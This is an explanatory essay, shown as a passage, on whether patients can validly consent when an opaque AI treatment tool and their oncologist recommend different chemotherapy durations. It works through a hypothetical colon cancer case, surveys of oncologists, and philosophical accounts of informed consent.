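# When an AI tool and the doctor recommend different treatments: can patients choose without understanding the reasoning?

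## What happens when an AI tool and the doctor recommend different treatments?

Some software now reaching hospitals names or ranks treatments for individual patients. These treatment recommendation tools may be predictive models trained on earlier patients' records, or language models like those behind chatbots. Sometimes a tool recommends a different treatment from the one the doctor had planned. The doctor can then keep to the plan, switch to the tool's option, or describe both and let the patient decide. Many doctors say they would let the patient decide, which seems to respect the patient's wishes when both treatments are medically acceptable. But the doctor may be unable to explain the tool's recommendation. Under medical law and ethics, patients should agree to treatment based on information they have understood, and it isn't clear how much, if anything, an unexplained recommendation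 adds to that information.

### Three months of chemotherapy or six

In a hypothetical case, a 66-year-old woman has had surgery for stage III colon cancer, which had reached nearby lymph nodes but no distant organs. Her cancer is in the lower-risk group because it had spread to no more than three nodes and had not broken through the outer surface of the bowel or attached to neighbouring organs. To kill any remaining cancer cells, her oncologist plans three months of FOLFOX, a chemotherapy combination of fluorouracil, folinic acid and oxaliplatin given by infusion every two weeks. The hospital's treatment recommendation tool, which the regulator has authorised, ranks a six-month course first. The oncologist knows what data the tool used and what it recommended, but nobody at the hospital can explain how the data led to that recommendation.

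The patient and the tool are fictional, but real patients face the choice between three and six months of chemotherapy. Oxaliplatin damages the sensory nerves, and the damage builds up with the total dose. Patients get numbness and tingling in their hands and feet, which for some lasts for years. Six months had been the standard course since 2004. The IDEA collaboration, an academic group that pooled six randomised trials from 12 countries, wanted to know whether half the treatment would cause less nerve damage without letting more cancers return.

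The trials randomly assigned nearly 13,000 patients to three or six months of chemotherapy. Their main measure was disease-free survival, the share of patients who are alive with no relapse and no new bowel cancer. The researchers decided in advance to call three months "non-inferior" only if they could rule out a loss of more than about 2.7 percentage points at three years. They could not rule it out for all patients together, although the observed gap was only 0.9 points (74.6% for three months against 75.5% for six months). Among lower-risk patients, the gap was close to zero. André, Meyerhardt and colleagues (2020) followed the same patients for a median of six years in *Effect of duration of adjuvant chemotherapy* and found no reduction in survival with the shorter course among lower-risk patients either.

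| Outcome | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival at three years, lower-risk patients | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Alive at five years, lower-risk patients | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| Nerve damage of grade 2 or worse during treatment or in the month after, all patients | 16.0% | 44.5% |
| Nerve damage lasting more than five years, Japanese trial only | 8% | 16% |

At roughly grade 2, the symptoms begin to interfere with what a person does. Much of the early damage fades, so the last row is a better guide to what a patient may have to live with, though it comes from only one of the six trials. SCOT, the largest of the six, found more nerve damage in both groups. Its report, *3 versus 6 months of adjuvant oxaliplatin-fluoropyrimidine combination therapy for colorectal cancer* (Iveson, Kerr and colleagues, 2018), recorded grade 2 or worse in 25% of patients after three months and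 58% after six. The patients with the worst nerve damage also reported a poorer quality of life.

On these figures the tool's preference for six months looks odd, and it would be very odd if the patient were taking CAPOX, which replaces the infused fluorouracil with capecitabine tablets. About 40% of the IDEA patients took CAPOX. For them, three months worked at least as well as six, and André and colleagues call the three-month course the standard of care. The evidence for FOLFOX is less settled. Across all risk groups, three-year disease-free survival with FOLFOX was 73.6% after three months and 76.0% after six, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For lower-risk patients on FOLFOX, André and colleagues judge the loss from the shorter course to be minimal and recommend that doctors discuss it with the patient, along with the risk to the nerves. The invented patient is on FOLFOX because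 a careful oncologist could defend either duration of that treatment.

Newer evidence leans towards the oncologist's plan. *Three Versus 6 Months of Adjuvant Oxaliplatin-Fluoropyrimidine Chemotherapy for Colorectal Cancer* (Iveson, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), the final report of SCOT, reports five-year survival in lower-risk stage III disease of 91.0% after three months and 89.1% after six. It recommends three months for most patients, with longer treatment only in exceptional cases and after careful discussion. SCOT supplied nearly a third of the IDEA patients, so this isn't independent confirmation, and the case for three months was weaker with FOLFOX in SCOT too. Doctors have also drawn different lessons from the same trials. *The Association of Oxaliplatin-Containing Adjuvant Chemotherapy Duration with Overall and Cancer-Specific Mortality*, a study of patients in routine care, repeats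 a description of the IDEA results as "a Rorschach test for investigators and clinicians" and lists conflicting recommendations.

The tool has two hypothetical versions. The bare version displays only the words "six months". The forecasting version displays this patient's predicted chance of being alive and disease-free after three years: 70% with three months of treatment and 75% with six.

She learns from the bare version only that the ranking went against her oncologist's plan, not how large the benefit is supposed to be or whether the ranking included nerve damage. The forecasting version at least helps her compare the benefit with the harm. Out of 100 patients like her, five more would be disease-free at three years with the longer course. Going by the trials, about 28 more would have nerve damage of grade 2 or worse around the time of treatment, and perhaps eight more would still have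 nerve damage after five years.

Her oncologist also has reason to be puzzled by the forecasts. Lower-risk patients in the trials had a three-year disease-free survival of about 83%, well above the 75% that the tool predicts for her even with the longer course. And the predicted gain of five points is twice the average gain that FOLFOX patients got from the extra three months. Her records may show a higher risk of relapse and a greater benefit from treatment than her stage suggests, or the forecast may be wrong. An oncologist who could follow the calculation would have a way to find out which explanation is right.

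### Consent, shared decisions and opacity

Informed consent is a capable patient's voluntary permission for treatment, given after a professional has disclosed the relevant information and the patient has understood it. A signature on a form is evidence of consent, but a patient can sign without giving informed consent. The long-running dispute over how much a patient has to understand predates AI.

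In shared decision-making, the doctor brings the evidence, the patient brings goals and preferences, and they choose the treatment together. This requires more than the patient's consent. The woman in the case could validly consent to three months of FOLFOX that her oncologist had chosen alone, as long as she understood what she was agreeing to, but in a shared decision she would have helped decide on three months.

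Glyn Elwyn, a physician who studies consultations, and his colleagues break the process into three steps in their three-talk model, revised in 2017. In team talk, the doctor makes clear that there is a choice, offers to help with it and asks what matters to the patient. In option talk, the doctor compares the alternatives and their likely benefits and harms. In decision talk, the doctor and patient work towards the option that best fits the patient's informed preferences. For the woman with colon cancer, team talk might include her work repairing clocks, or her experience of nursing a sister through a relapse. Option talk would cover the figures in the table, and in decision talk she and the doctor would consider those figures in light of what she had said.

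The oncologist raises the disagreement with the tool during option talk. With the forecasting version, the oncologist can present a number alongside the trial results and warn that the two don't match, but with the bare version, the oncologist can report little more than the ranking. Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, a guide for clinicians, advise doctors to respond to worries about unexplained AI by saying openly what they know and don't know about it, and by sharing study results on the tool's accuracy and safety. That is sensible advice, but it works only if someone has done such studies on similar patients.

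Not every medical choice needs this much conversation. A patient with a burst appendix, for example, doesn't need to weigh her values at length. A preference-sensitive decision is a choice between medically acceptable options whose best answer depends on what the patient values. Choosing between three and six months of FOLFOX for lower-risk disease is such a decision. The difference in cancer outcomes is small and uncertain, while the difference in nerve damage is large and well established. Trials can't be used to determine how many months of numb fingers are worth a slightly lower chance of relapse. Given the same evidence, a clock repairer could reasonably choose three months, and someone who lies awake worrying about recurrence could reasonably choose six. This matters for the argument because if six months were plainly better or plainly worse, the oncologist's first duty would be to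 find out which and say so.

A tool is opaque, or a "black box", when the people who use it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Opacity therefore depends on the user. An engineer may be able to trace a calculation that an oncologist cannot, and an oncologist may be able to follow one that most patients cannot. Explainability is the degree to which people can be given true and usable reasons for the tool's output. The reasons must be both, because a printout of several million numerical weights is true but useless, and a simple explanation based on tumour biology may have nothing to do with the calculation. *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, published in July 2026, treats opacity as a problem for doctors before it is one for patients, because an oncologist who cannot see how a system reached a recommendation cannot properly supervise it.

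### The tools in use

Some tools that bear on treatment choice are much more transparent than others. Calculators such as PREDICT, which British doctors use after breast cancer surgery, are among the most transparent. PREDICT uses the patient's age and the features of her tumour to estimate survival with and without further treatment, from equations that anyone can look up. Other tools match a patient's details against published guidelines, so a doctor can check the answer against the guideline. *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, a study from August 2026, tested one for tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists agree on a treatment plan. But it concluded that no existing tool yet deals properly with the current problems of clinical oncology.

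Models that work from images are harder to follow. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised ArteraAI Prostate, which combines digital images of biopsy tissue with clinical data to predict how a man's prostate cancer will develop. Doctors also ask language models about treatment, sometimes through products for clinicians such as OpenEvidence. A language model can give a fluent rationale for its suggestion, which makes it look less opaque than the bare suggestion in the running case, but the rationale may not describe what actually produced the suggestion.

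AI tools and doctors do disagree in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Tumor Evolution*, a June 2026 review, notes that in some studies the AI's recommendations differed from the oncologists' decisions, sometimes because of differences in patients' values. In those cases, the doctor may have heard something from the patient that was not in the data.

### What oncologists say they would do

In *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*, Hantel, Walsh and colleagues (2024) asked oncologists across the United States about a case much like this one. They mailed questionnaires to a random sample of 399 oncologists from a national register of health care providers, but 12 were undeliverable. Between November 2022 and July 2023, 204 oncologists in 37 states completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 52.7%. Sixty of them worked mainly in academic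 hospitals or clinics. More than half had no training in AI, and only 45.3% said they were familiar with clinical decision models, the type that selects a treatment.

Asked who must be able to explain a decision model before clinics may use it, 84.8% of the oncologists said that oncologists must, and 23.0% said that patients must as well. Only 7.8% would accept a model that researchers alone could explain. For models that only predict a patient's outlook, 13.8% thought that patients needed to be able to explain them. If the oncologists applied their answers about decision models to the running case, more than four in five would keep the tool out of the clinic, because the woman's doctor cannot explain it.

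The survey then described an FDA-approved model that selected a different regimen from the one the oncologist had planned to recommend. The most common answer, chosen by 75 of the 204 oncologists (36.8%), was to present both options and let the patient decide. The share was almost the same (34.5%) among the 148 who had said that patients need not be able to explain a decision model.

Hantel and colleagues remark that the answers were sometimes paradoxical, because oncologists did not expect patients to understand the AI but did expect them to make decisions about its recommendations. The 34.5% amounts to 51 respondents who held both views, a quarter of the whole sample. The two views can be consistent, since a patient who cannot explain a model might still choose well between two courses of chemotherapy if given good information about relapse and nerve damage. They are harder to reconcile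 if the doctor presents the second option mainly because the software selected it, and cannot tell the patient anything about why. The answer that respondents chose fits either situation. It also leaves open whether the oncologist would help the patient decide, as in Elwyn's decision talk, or would present both options and leave the patient to choose alone.

Compared with oncologists in other settings, academic oncologists had about three times the odds of choosing the AI's recommendation over their own initial one (odds ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 6.47). They also seemed more willing to defer to the patient (odds ratio 2.56), but that result deserves less weight because its P value of .02 narrowly missed the threshold of .017 that the researchers had set to allow for several comparisons. Academic oncologists were also much less inclined to insist that patients be able to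 explain a model. More of them had been trained in AI (73% against 35%), which may have made them more comfortable with it, but the survey cannot show whether this explains the differences. All of these estimates are rough because the sample included only 60 academic oncologists.

Most respondents also thought that patients should consent to the use of AI in the first place, 81.4% for treatment decisions and 56.4% for diagnosis. Three-quarters (76.5%) thought that oncologists should protect patients from biased AI, but only 27.9% were confident that they could tell how representative a model's data were. While 90.7% held developers responsible for medico-legal problems that AI might cause, fewer than half (47.1%) thought that physicians shared the responsibility. A doctor who cannot judge the tool and doubts that she is responsible for its errors has reasons to let someone else decide. But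 the survey didn't cover motives, so it would be unfair to infer that doctors leave the choice to patients to avoid liability.

The survey is now dated. The first questionnaires went out two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so most respondents would have had little or no experience of the situation they were asked about. When the survey was published in 2024, Hantel said in Dana-Farber's *Study provides a first look at oncologists' views on ethical implications* that cancer doctors were using AI mainly for diagnosis and that treatment recommendations might soon follow. The oncologists were therefore predicting how they would act in a hypothetical case, and they may act differently in a clinic that is running late.

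No later survey appears to have asked oncologists the same question. The closest recent evidence, from interviews, suggests that doctors intend to keep more control over the decision. In *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, a December 2025 study of mental health care, physicians expected AI recommendations to need their "stamp of approval", and one family doctor described the AI's output as extra information for a decision that remained the doctor's. The interviews were with psychiatrists and family doctors, so they don't show how common that attitude is among oncologists.

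Patients may prefer that a clinician make the final decision. The patient survey in *Artificial intelligence in oncology* asked what would make AI more acceptable, and 84% of respondents chose an assurance that healthcare professionals would remain involved. Some wrote that the final decision should rest with a qualified clinician. They were describing worries about AI in general, and probably few were thinking of a disagreement between a tool and their own oncologist. Still, a patient who feels that way would not be reassured to be left to choose between the six months of treatment the software recommends and the three her doctor recommends.

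## What must a patient understand for consent to be valid?

Even when no software is involved, a patient might understand three different things about a recommendation. The oncologist recommends three months of FOLFOX to the woman with colon cancer, and treatment can't start until she agrees. She might understand her options and their likely consequences: she could have three months or six, and the longer course may slightly lower her risk of relapse but makes lasting numbness in her hands more likely. She might also understand the oncologist's reasons for recommending three months, such as that survival differs very little between the two courses among lower-risk patients, and that the patient repairs clocks. And she might understand how the recommendation was produced, which here means the oncologist's training and habits of judgement and, less directly, the statistics of the IDEA trials.

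When people say that a patient "didn't understand", they often don't distinguish between the treatment options, the reasons for recommending one, and the technical workings behind those reasons. A patient could know her options well without knowing why her oncologist prefers one of them, or fully understand the reasons without being able to explain what a non-inferiority margin is. Philosophers of consent have mostly argued about how well a patient must understand the options. They have written less about reasons, and none of the main theories requires her to understand the workings for their own sake.

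### Authorisation and capacity

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguish two senses of informed consent. Many later writers adopt or argue against their account. In the institutional sense, consent counts if it satisfies the rules of the hospital or the law. In the other sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorisation, which means that the patient intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without being substantially controlled by anyone else. Their example is a 19-year-old who, after long discussion, agrees to give a kidney to her twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is 21. She has authorised the operation autonomously, but her consent has no legal effect.

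Authorising a treatment means more than going along with it. A patient who authorises a treatment uses her own authority and takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who merely submits to the doctor with a child who submits to a school principal's punishment but hasn't permitted it. Many doctors seem to have understood informed consent differently. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, report a 1982 survey in which only 26% of American physicians mentioned permission or agreement when asked what the term meant, while most described giving the patient information.

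"Substantial" understanding is less than complete understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as typically sufficient when the patient fully understands a full disclosure, but Beauchamp and Faden think nobody could meet that test. They require patients to understand only material information, which is whatever a reasonable patient would need to decide among the alternatives. Some writers ask instead what this particular patient would consider significant. The woman would therefore have to know that six months is possible, roughly what it might gain her, and what it might do to her hands, but she wouldn't have to remember the exact percentages.

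It is less clear whether she needs the oncologist's reasons. Beauchamp and Faden's list of the elements of consent includes understanding the recommendation, which could mean knowing why the oncologist favours three months or only that the oncologist does. In the earlier book, they call it "a matter of indifference" where a proposal comes from, so she could autonomously authorise a plan that came from her sister or a leaflet. But the origin can be material to a particular patient. If the oncologist preferred three months because the infusion unit was short of chairs, she would want to know that before agreeing. On this theory, reasons and workings matter when they would affect her decision.

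A related question is whether a patient is capable of deciding at all. In *Assessing Patients' Capacities to Consent to Treatment* (1988), the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described four abilities: understanding the relevant information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning with it and expressing a choice. The casebook *Bioethics Legal and Clinical Case Studies* notes that only some accounts include appreciation, but it might belong because a patient can understand a risk without believing that it applies to them. Suppose the woman understands that oxaliplatin often damages the nerves, yet is certain that her own hands, after forty years of fine work, are too strong for that.

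Appelbaum and Grisso meant the patient's own reasoning. A clinician assessing the woman's capacity would check whether she can weigh relapse against numbness and reach a choice that follows from what she cares about, and wouldn't expect her to reproduce the oncologist's argument. But even a capable patient needs information to reason with. If all she hears is "I'd have three months", she can do little more than express a choice.

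### Consent as communication

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill describe consent as a waiver. Everyone has claims against being cut, drugged or touched, and a person who consents waives some of those claims for a particular purpose. If the woman agrees to three months of FOLFOX, she waives her claim against receiving those drugs for three months, but not for a fourth. Manson and O'Neill also see informing a patient as communication between two people, and object to treating information as a substance that doctors pour into patients. An oncologist who asks for the waiver must therefore follow the ordinary norms of honest communication by speaking intelligibly, keeping to what is relevant and not misleading her.

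In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty (2020) interprets Manson and O'Neill as holding that the patient must understand whatever the doctor is required to disclose, because communication fails if the listener doesn't understand. On this reading, their view requires about as much understanding of the options as Faden and Beauchamp's does.

It treats reasons differently, though. An oncologist who says "I recommend three months" is making a claim, and an honest speaker should have grounds for a claim and be ready to give them to anyone who asks. The woman doesn't have to ask. It seems to follow that a recommendation without reasons can be part of an honest consent discussion, as long as the oncologist doesn't overstate the grounds for it and tells her if it is only a hunch.

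### Does everything the doctor says have to sink in?

Research guidelines are usually written on the assumption that a patient must understand whatever a doctor must tell them. Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, argues that this understanding is a goal to aim for, and that consent can be valid without it. He was writing about medical research, where many participants wrongly assume that everything in the trial serves their own treatment, an error known as the therapeutic misconception. If such errors invalidated consent, researchers would have to stop many trials that are otherwise ethical.

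*Understanding, interests and informed consent* (Bromwich 2014) reconstructs his argument from the premise that understanding matters because it lets people protect their interests. On this view, if independent reviewers have confirmed that a trial's benefits to the participant outweigh its risks to her, her interests are safe even if she misjudges that balance. Bromwich replies that hardly any trials meet this condition. Even a trial of two standard treatments usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies that the researchers need and the patient doesn't.

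That reply doesn't apply to ordinary treatment, where nobody takes biopsies for the sake of the data. But Sreenivasan's argument has a different problem in the running case. Reviewers could confirm that both courses are medically acceptable, but not that the longer one would be in this woman's interests, because that depends on her values. If she hasn't understood the nerve damage, nobody has protected her interest in the use of her hands. The argument is weakest for the preference-sensitive decisions that doctors are most inclined to leave to patients.

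Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, think that disclosure and understanding have separate purposes. They imagine a drug trial in which the researcher tells a participant about risks A and B and warns that there may be unknown ones. In one version, A and B are the only risks she knows about. In the other, she also knows about risk C but doesn't disclose it. The participant understands the same things in both versions, yet his consent seems valid only in the first. Millum and Bromwich therefore attribute the fault in the second version to the researcher's conduct rather than to the participant's understanding, because she controls his decision by withholding risk C.

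From this they derive a fairly broad duty of disclosure. The person seeking consent must disclose, in terms the other person can follow, whatever she knows, has reason to think relevant and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear. They require the patient to understand much less. The patient has to know that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be permitting. The woman's consent to chemotherapy infusions every two weeks for six months would be valid even if she hadn't taken in the nerve damage, provided the oncologist had explained it properly.

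That is hard to accept when her work depends on her fingers. Millum and Bromwich answer that the consent process is also meant to help people make good decisions, and that the duty to help grows with the stakes. They describe a man called Billy who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial of brain implants. Billy may know enough to permit the surgery, but they agree that it seems wrong to enrol him. By the same reasoning, an oncologist who noticed that the woman hadn't registered the nerve damage should stop and explain it again. Whether her consent was invalid or merely unwise affects whether the oncologist has violated her rights, but it makes little difference to what the oncologist should do.

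Dougherty sets a stronger requirement, that the patient be in a good enough position to decide. Even an honest and thorough explanation may not put her there, so it doesn't guarantee valid consent. But he allows that a patient who declines to hear some of the details can still consent, just as people who accept terms and conditions without reading them can't complain afterwards that they didn't know what was in them. A patient who tries to understand the details and fails can sometimes accept the risk too, if she knows roughly how likely and how bad the outcomes are. The woman needn't know what a sensory neuropathy is, as long as she knows that people quite often develop problems with their hands that can last for years.

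None of this strongly supports the idea that the woman must understand the oncologist's reasons. Millum and Bromwich's test would usually oblige the oncologist to give them, since the oncologist knows them and she would expect to hear them. But if nobody has any reasons to give, none are being withheld. Their account also includes a separate duty to be competent, which a doctor breaches by not knowing a risk that other experts in the field know well. An oncologist who couldn't give a reason because they hadn't kept up with the trials would breach that duty, even if her consent was valid.

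### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors have long prescribed drugs that nobody could explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but it was 1971 before the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it works by blocking the production of substances called prostaglandins. Psychiatrists have used lithium for what is now called bipolar disorder since John Cade's report of 1949, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Patients could still validly consent to taking aspirin before 1971.

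A patient can validly consent to a treatment even if no one knows how it works, and all the theories above can explain why. A drug's mechanism is rarely material to the patient's decision, and the doctor isn't withholding it if no one has discovered it. Patients who take well-understood drugs seldom know the mechanism either.

The comparison with lithium proves less about recommendations, because psychiatrists can explain why they recommend lithium even though they don't know exactly how it works. Trials have measured its effects, so a psychiatrist can tell a patient roughly how much it lowers the chance of another episode and warn her about the risks to her kidneys and thyroid. She can understand her options without knowing the mechanism. The psychiatrist can also explain why lithium suits her in particular: she has had several manic episodes, her kidneys are healthy and another drug has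 failed.

Suppose the oncologist, still without any software, tells the woman to have six months of chemotherapy and can't say why. Pharmacologists may know a great deal about how oxaliplatin damages the DNA of cancer cells, but that doesn't give her a reason to take it for that long. If the oncologist also gives her the IDEA figures, she knows the options well enough to consent, and she can decide on the figures alone. The advice itself doesn't yet have the kind of support that lithium has. That would require a comparison showing that patients who followed the oncologist's unexplained advice did better than similar patients who didn't.

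When doctors don't know how a drug works, it is also harder for them to predict when it will do harm, a problem that has little to do with consent. Vane's discovery that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, which help to protect the stomach lining, helped to explain why aspirin can make the stomach bleed. Doctors have the same problem when they don't know how a method of choosing treatments works.

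### Taking the oncologist's word for it

Almost everything the woman knows about chemotherapy came from other people. Her oncologist also relies on others, having read the IDEA results without checking the data, and the IDEA researchers relied on the teams who ran the individual trials. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this kind of reliance is not irrational. If a layperson has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for a belief, she can rationally adopt the belief without knowing those reasons or being able to assess them. Insisting on working it out herself would often be less rational. One of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported an experiment that no single person could have carried out.

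*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) discusses a model that Wilkinson and Levy call "scaffolded autonomy", in which support from other people is part of what makes a decision autonomous. People who buy a house, for example, consult lawyers and relatives, and we still regard the purchase as their own decision. The paper also cites research showing that people rate their own understanding of something more highly when they believe that experts understand it and that they have access to those experts. Relying on experts in this way is sensible, but it means that a patient may feel well informed mainly because her oncologist understands the treatment.

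In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures, O'Neill argued that people should try to place trust well, which takes some active checking, rather than seek more trust for its own sake. The woman can't audit the IDEA statistics, but she can ask why three months, consider whether the answer makes sense, notice whether the oncologist admits to being unsure, and get a second opinion. If she does some of this and then takes the oncologist's word, she has chosen whom to believe. Someone who takes it because she assumes patients aren't supposed to argue has only gone along, in Faden and Beauchamp's sense.

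The expertise also has to match the question. The oncologist's word is good evidence about relapse rates but poor evidence about how much numb fingers would matter to this woman, unless they have talked about her clocks. She is free to leave that judgement to the oncologist as well, and Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient may autonomously authorise a doctor to make all her treatment decisions. But she has then authorised the oncologist to choose. She hasn't decided that six months would be worth it, so a note in her file saying "patient preferred six months" would be wrong.

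### What patients understand in practice

Little consent would be valid if patients had to understand everything they were told. In *Informed consent*, Falagas and colleagues (2009) reviewed more than four decades of research. Patients showed adequate overall understanding in only 6 of 21 studies of surgery, and adequate understanding of the risks in 5 of 14. These are counts of studies, so they don't measure the share of patients who understood.

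Shares are available for people taking part in clinical trials. Tam and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled the results of many studies:

| What participants understood | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| They were free to leave the trial at any time | 75.8% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
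| Other treatment was available if they left | 64.1% |
| At least one risk, which they could name | 54.9% |

Patients' understanding varies widely around the averages. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested what participants knew, excluding any that only asked whether they felt informed. The share who understood that chance would decide their treatment was 10% in one study and 96% in a subgroup of another. In a small American study of cancer patients, only 20% understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks, and more than 30% didn't know that alternative treatments were available. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspect that patients understand ordinary treatment no better, because trial staff probably explain things more thoroughly. This is an inference, but the surgical studies are consistent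 with it.

Some of these low scores reflect poor memory. A few participants answered the questions up to five years after consenting. In one study, some patients could look up the answers in the consent form, and everyone in one such group answered correctly about the risks. The woman might have weighed the figures for nerve damage properly before her first infusion and forgotten them by her third.

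Patients are also bad at judging how much they have understood, so a patient who says she is happy with the explanation may well not have understood it. In an Argentine study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska include, 51.4% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested. *Any progress in informed consenting for cancer treatment?*, a survey at a cancer centre, found that patients generally felt well informed, although many couldn't correctly state their diagnosis (some wrote just "cancer") or the aim of their treatment. In *Valid consent in the acute hospital setting*, 50 of 52 patients were satisfied that their decision had been informed, while about a quarter were unhappy with what they had heard about the alternatives.

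Nearly all of this research concerns the options or the rules of a trial, so it doesn't show how many patients could say why their doctor recommended one treatment over another. The question about randomisation comes closest, because it tests whether participants understand how their treatment is chosen. Only about half of the participants in Tam and colleagues' review understood randomisation. But the bioethicist David Wendler, whom Dougherty cites, has argued that researchers must disclose randomisation but that participants don't have to understand it.

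If a hospital refused to accept a patient's consent unless she understood how a piece of software had reached its recommendation, it would be applying a standard that patients can't meet for their own oncologists' advice. Testing Treatments' *Information and consent* objects to a similar inconsistency in research, and argues that the standard of consent should be the same whether people receive a treatment inside or outside a formal study. The standard also shouldn't depend on the source of the advice. The woman needs the same facts about relapse and her hands whether the software or her doctor suggested six months.

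Poor comprehension may show that ordinary consent is bad, not that the standard is too high. Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that the law should require physicians to ensure that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. Experts on consent are unsure how strict to be. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel of experts who agreed on the facts that people must understand before giving samples to a biobank. About a third of potential participants still hadn't understood all of them after a second attempt, yet on several items more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who hadn't understood. Millum and Bromwich think this reluctance was justified because the research carried little risk. They would expect more understanding where more is at stake, and six months of chemotherapy carries far more risk than giving a blood sample.

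Reasons that a patient hasn't understood are different from reasons that nobody can give her. When the woman accepts her oncologist's recommendation of three months, she may not follow the reasoning, but she can ask for it, and so can another oncologist who thinks it is wrong. If nobody can give the reasons, her oncologist can still tell her how often similar advice has been right, if someone has checked. If nobody has, it would be hard to explain why the recommendation should affect her decision at all.

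## Does an unexplained AI recommendation undermine consent?

Some philosophers think that an opaque tool damages consent even if it is accurate. Their papers differ in detail, but most share an argument with four steps:

1. A patient who consents to a recommended treatment needs reasons for the recommendation, so that she can weigh it against her own concerns.
2. She relies on her doctor to supply those reasons.
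3. An opaque tool gives the doctor no reasons to pass on.
4. The patient therefore cannot weigh the tool's recommendation, and if she follows it, her consent is not properly informed.

In the running case, the woman might agree to six months of FOLFOX because the tool ranked it first, even though neither she nor her oncologist could say what in her records led to that ranking.

### The case against opaque tools

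In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* (2021), Bjerring and Busch start from the prediction that AI will become more accurate than doctors. If it does, they argue, doctors will be obliged to align their verdicts with the AI's unless something outweighs that obligation. But doctors won't be able to follow how such complex systems work. Bjerring and Busch think the resulting "black-box medicine" conflicts with patient-centred care, in which doctor and patient share information, deliberate together and reach a common understanding.

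Whether an unexplained recommendation undermines consent depends heavily on the supposed obligation to follow the tool. If the oncologist is free to ignore the tool, its opacity is only a nuisance. But an oncologist who has to follow it must give up a plan they can explain for one they can't. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, criticize many papers for equating the use of an opaque tool with letting it decide. Bjerring and Busch at least argue that using such a tool leads to letting it decide, but their argument depends on a prediction about accuracy.

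According to Chan's *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens worry in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020) that a doctor who relies on an opaque tool can't give the patient real advice about which treatment to choose. They also doubt that reporting a few facts alongside the tool's ranking would solve the problem, since someone would have to decide which facts were essential. One patient might want to know how long she is likely to live, and another whether she will be able to think clearly.

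Chan's own argument rests on the Core Claim that doctors can't treat patients effectively, and with respect for their dignity and autonomy, unless they can explain their diagnoses and treatment recommendations. These values come from the American Medical Association's code of ethics, which gives patients the right to ask their doctor about their health and recommended treatment and to get answers. Chan also argues that a patient who hears the grounds for a frightening diagnosis is less likely to deny it, and that one who knows why she is having a treatment is more likely to persevere through the side effects.

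Suppose the woman follows the tool's recommendation, and by the fourth month she can no longer feel the springs in her clocks. She asks why she should continue. Her oncologist can tell her that FOLFOX patients in the trials did slightly better on average with six months of treatment, but not why the tool predicted a larger benefit for her.

That would be a failure of care, but it isn't obviously a failure of consent. Chan concedes that the doctor can tell the patient roughly what side effects each treatment has, but argues that the patient may still be unable to choose without knowing the reasons for the recommendation and for the predicted chance of success. The main theories of consent don't support this, because they base consent on whether the patient understands her options, and she can learn about those from the trial figures.

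The argument works better if it starts from a narrower premise, which hardly anyone would deny, that the tool's *recommendation* should count in the patient's decision only if she has some reason to give it weight. Most replies to the argument are about what kind of reason is good enough.

### Benefit without an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known reply in *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019). In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he writes that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. His examples include aspirin and lithium. London thinks the results of rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories offered to explain them, and that choosing a less accurate model because it can be explained puts patients at risk. He thinks doctors should ask for proof that a tool works and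 worry less about how it works.

Chan objects that a psychiatrist can at least say why lithium suits a particular patient, while the user of an opaque tool can't say why its recommendation does. Even if the developers publish the ages and ethnic backgrounds of the people in their data, nobody can tell how much weight the model gives to those features. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can still compare the patient with the people in the training data, as with the participants in a drug trial. This comparison would identify a patient whom the data represent badly. It would be less helpful for the woman in the running case, whose age and cancer are both common. Her oncologist could find thousands of similar patients in the data and still not know why her forecast was so far below the trial average.

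Drugs and models also differ in how well their results carry over to new places. One paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images ungradable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a fault in the model and its data, which open development practices would reveal. They add that a model with a plausible explanation can be wrong too. That seems right, but London's standard is still harder to meet than the comparison with aspirin suggests, because a hospital can't simply rely on an impressive trial from somewhere else.

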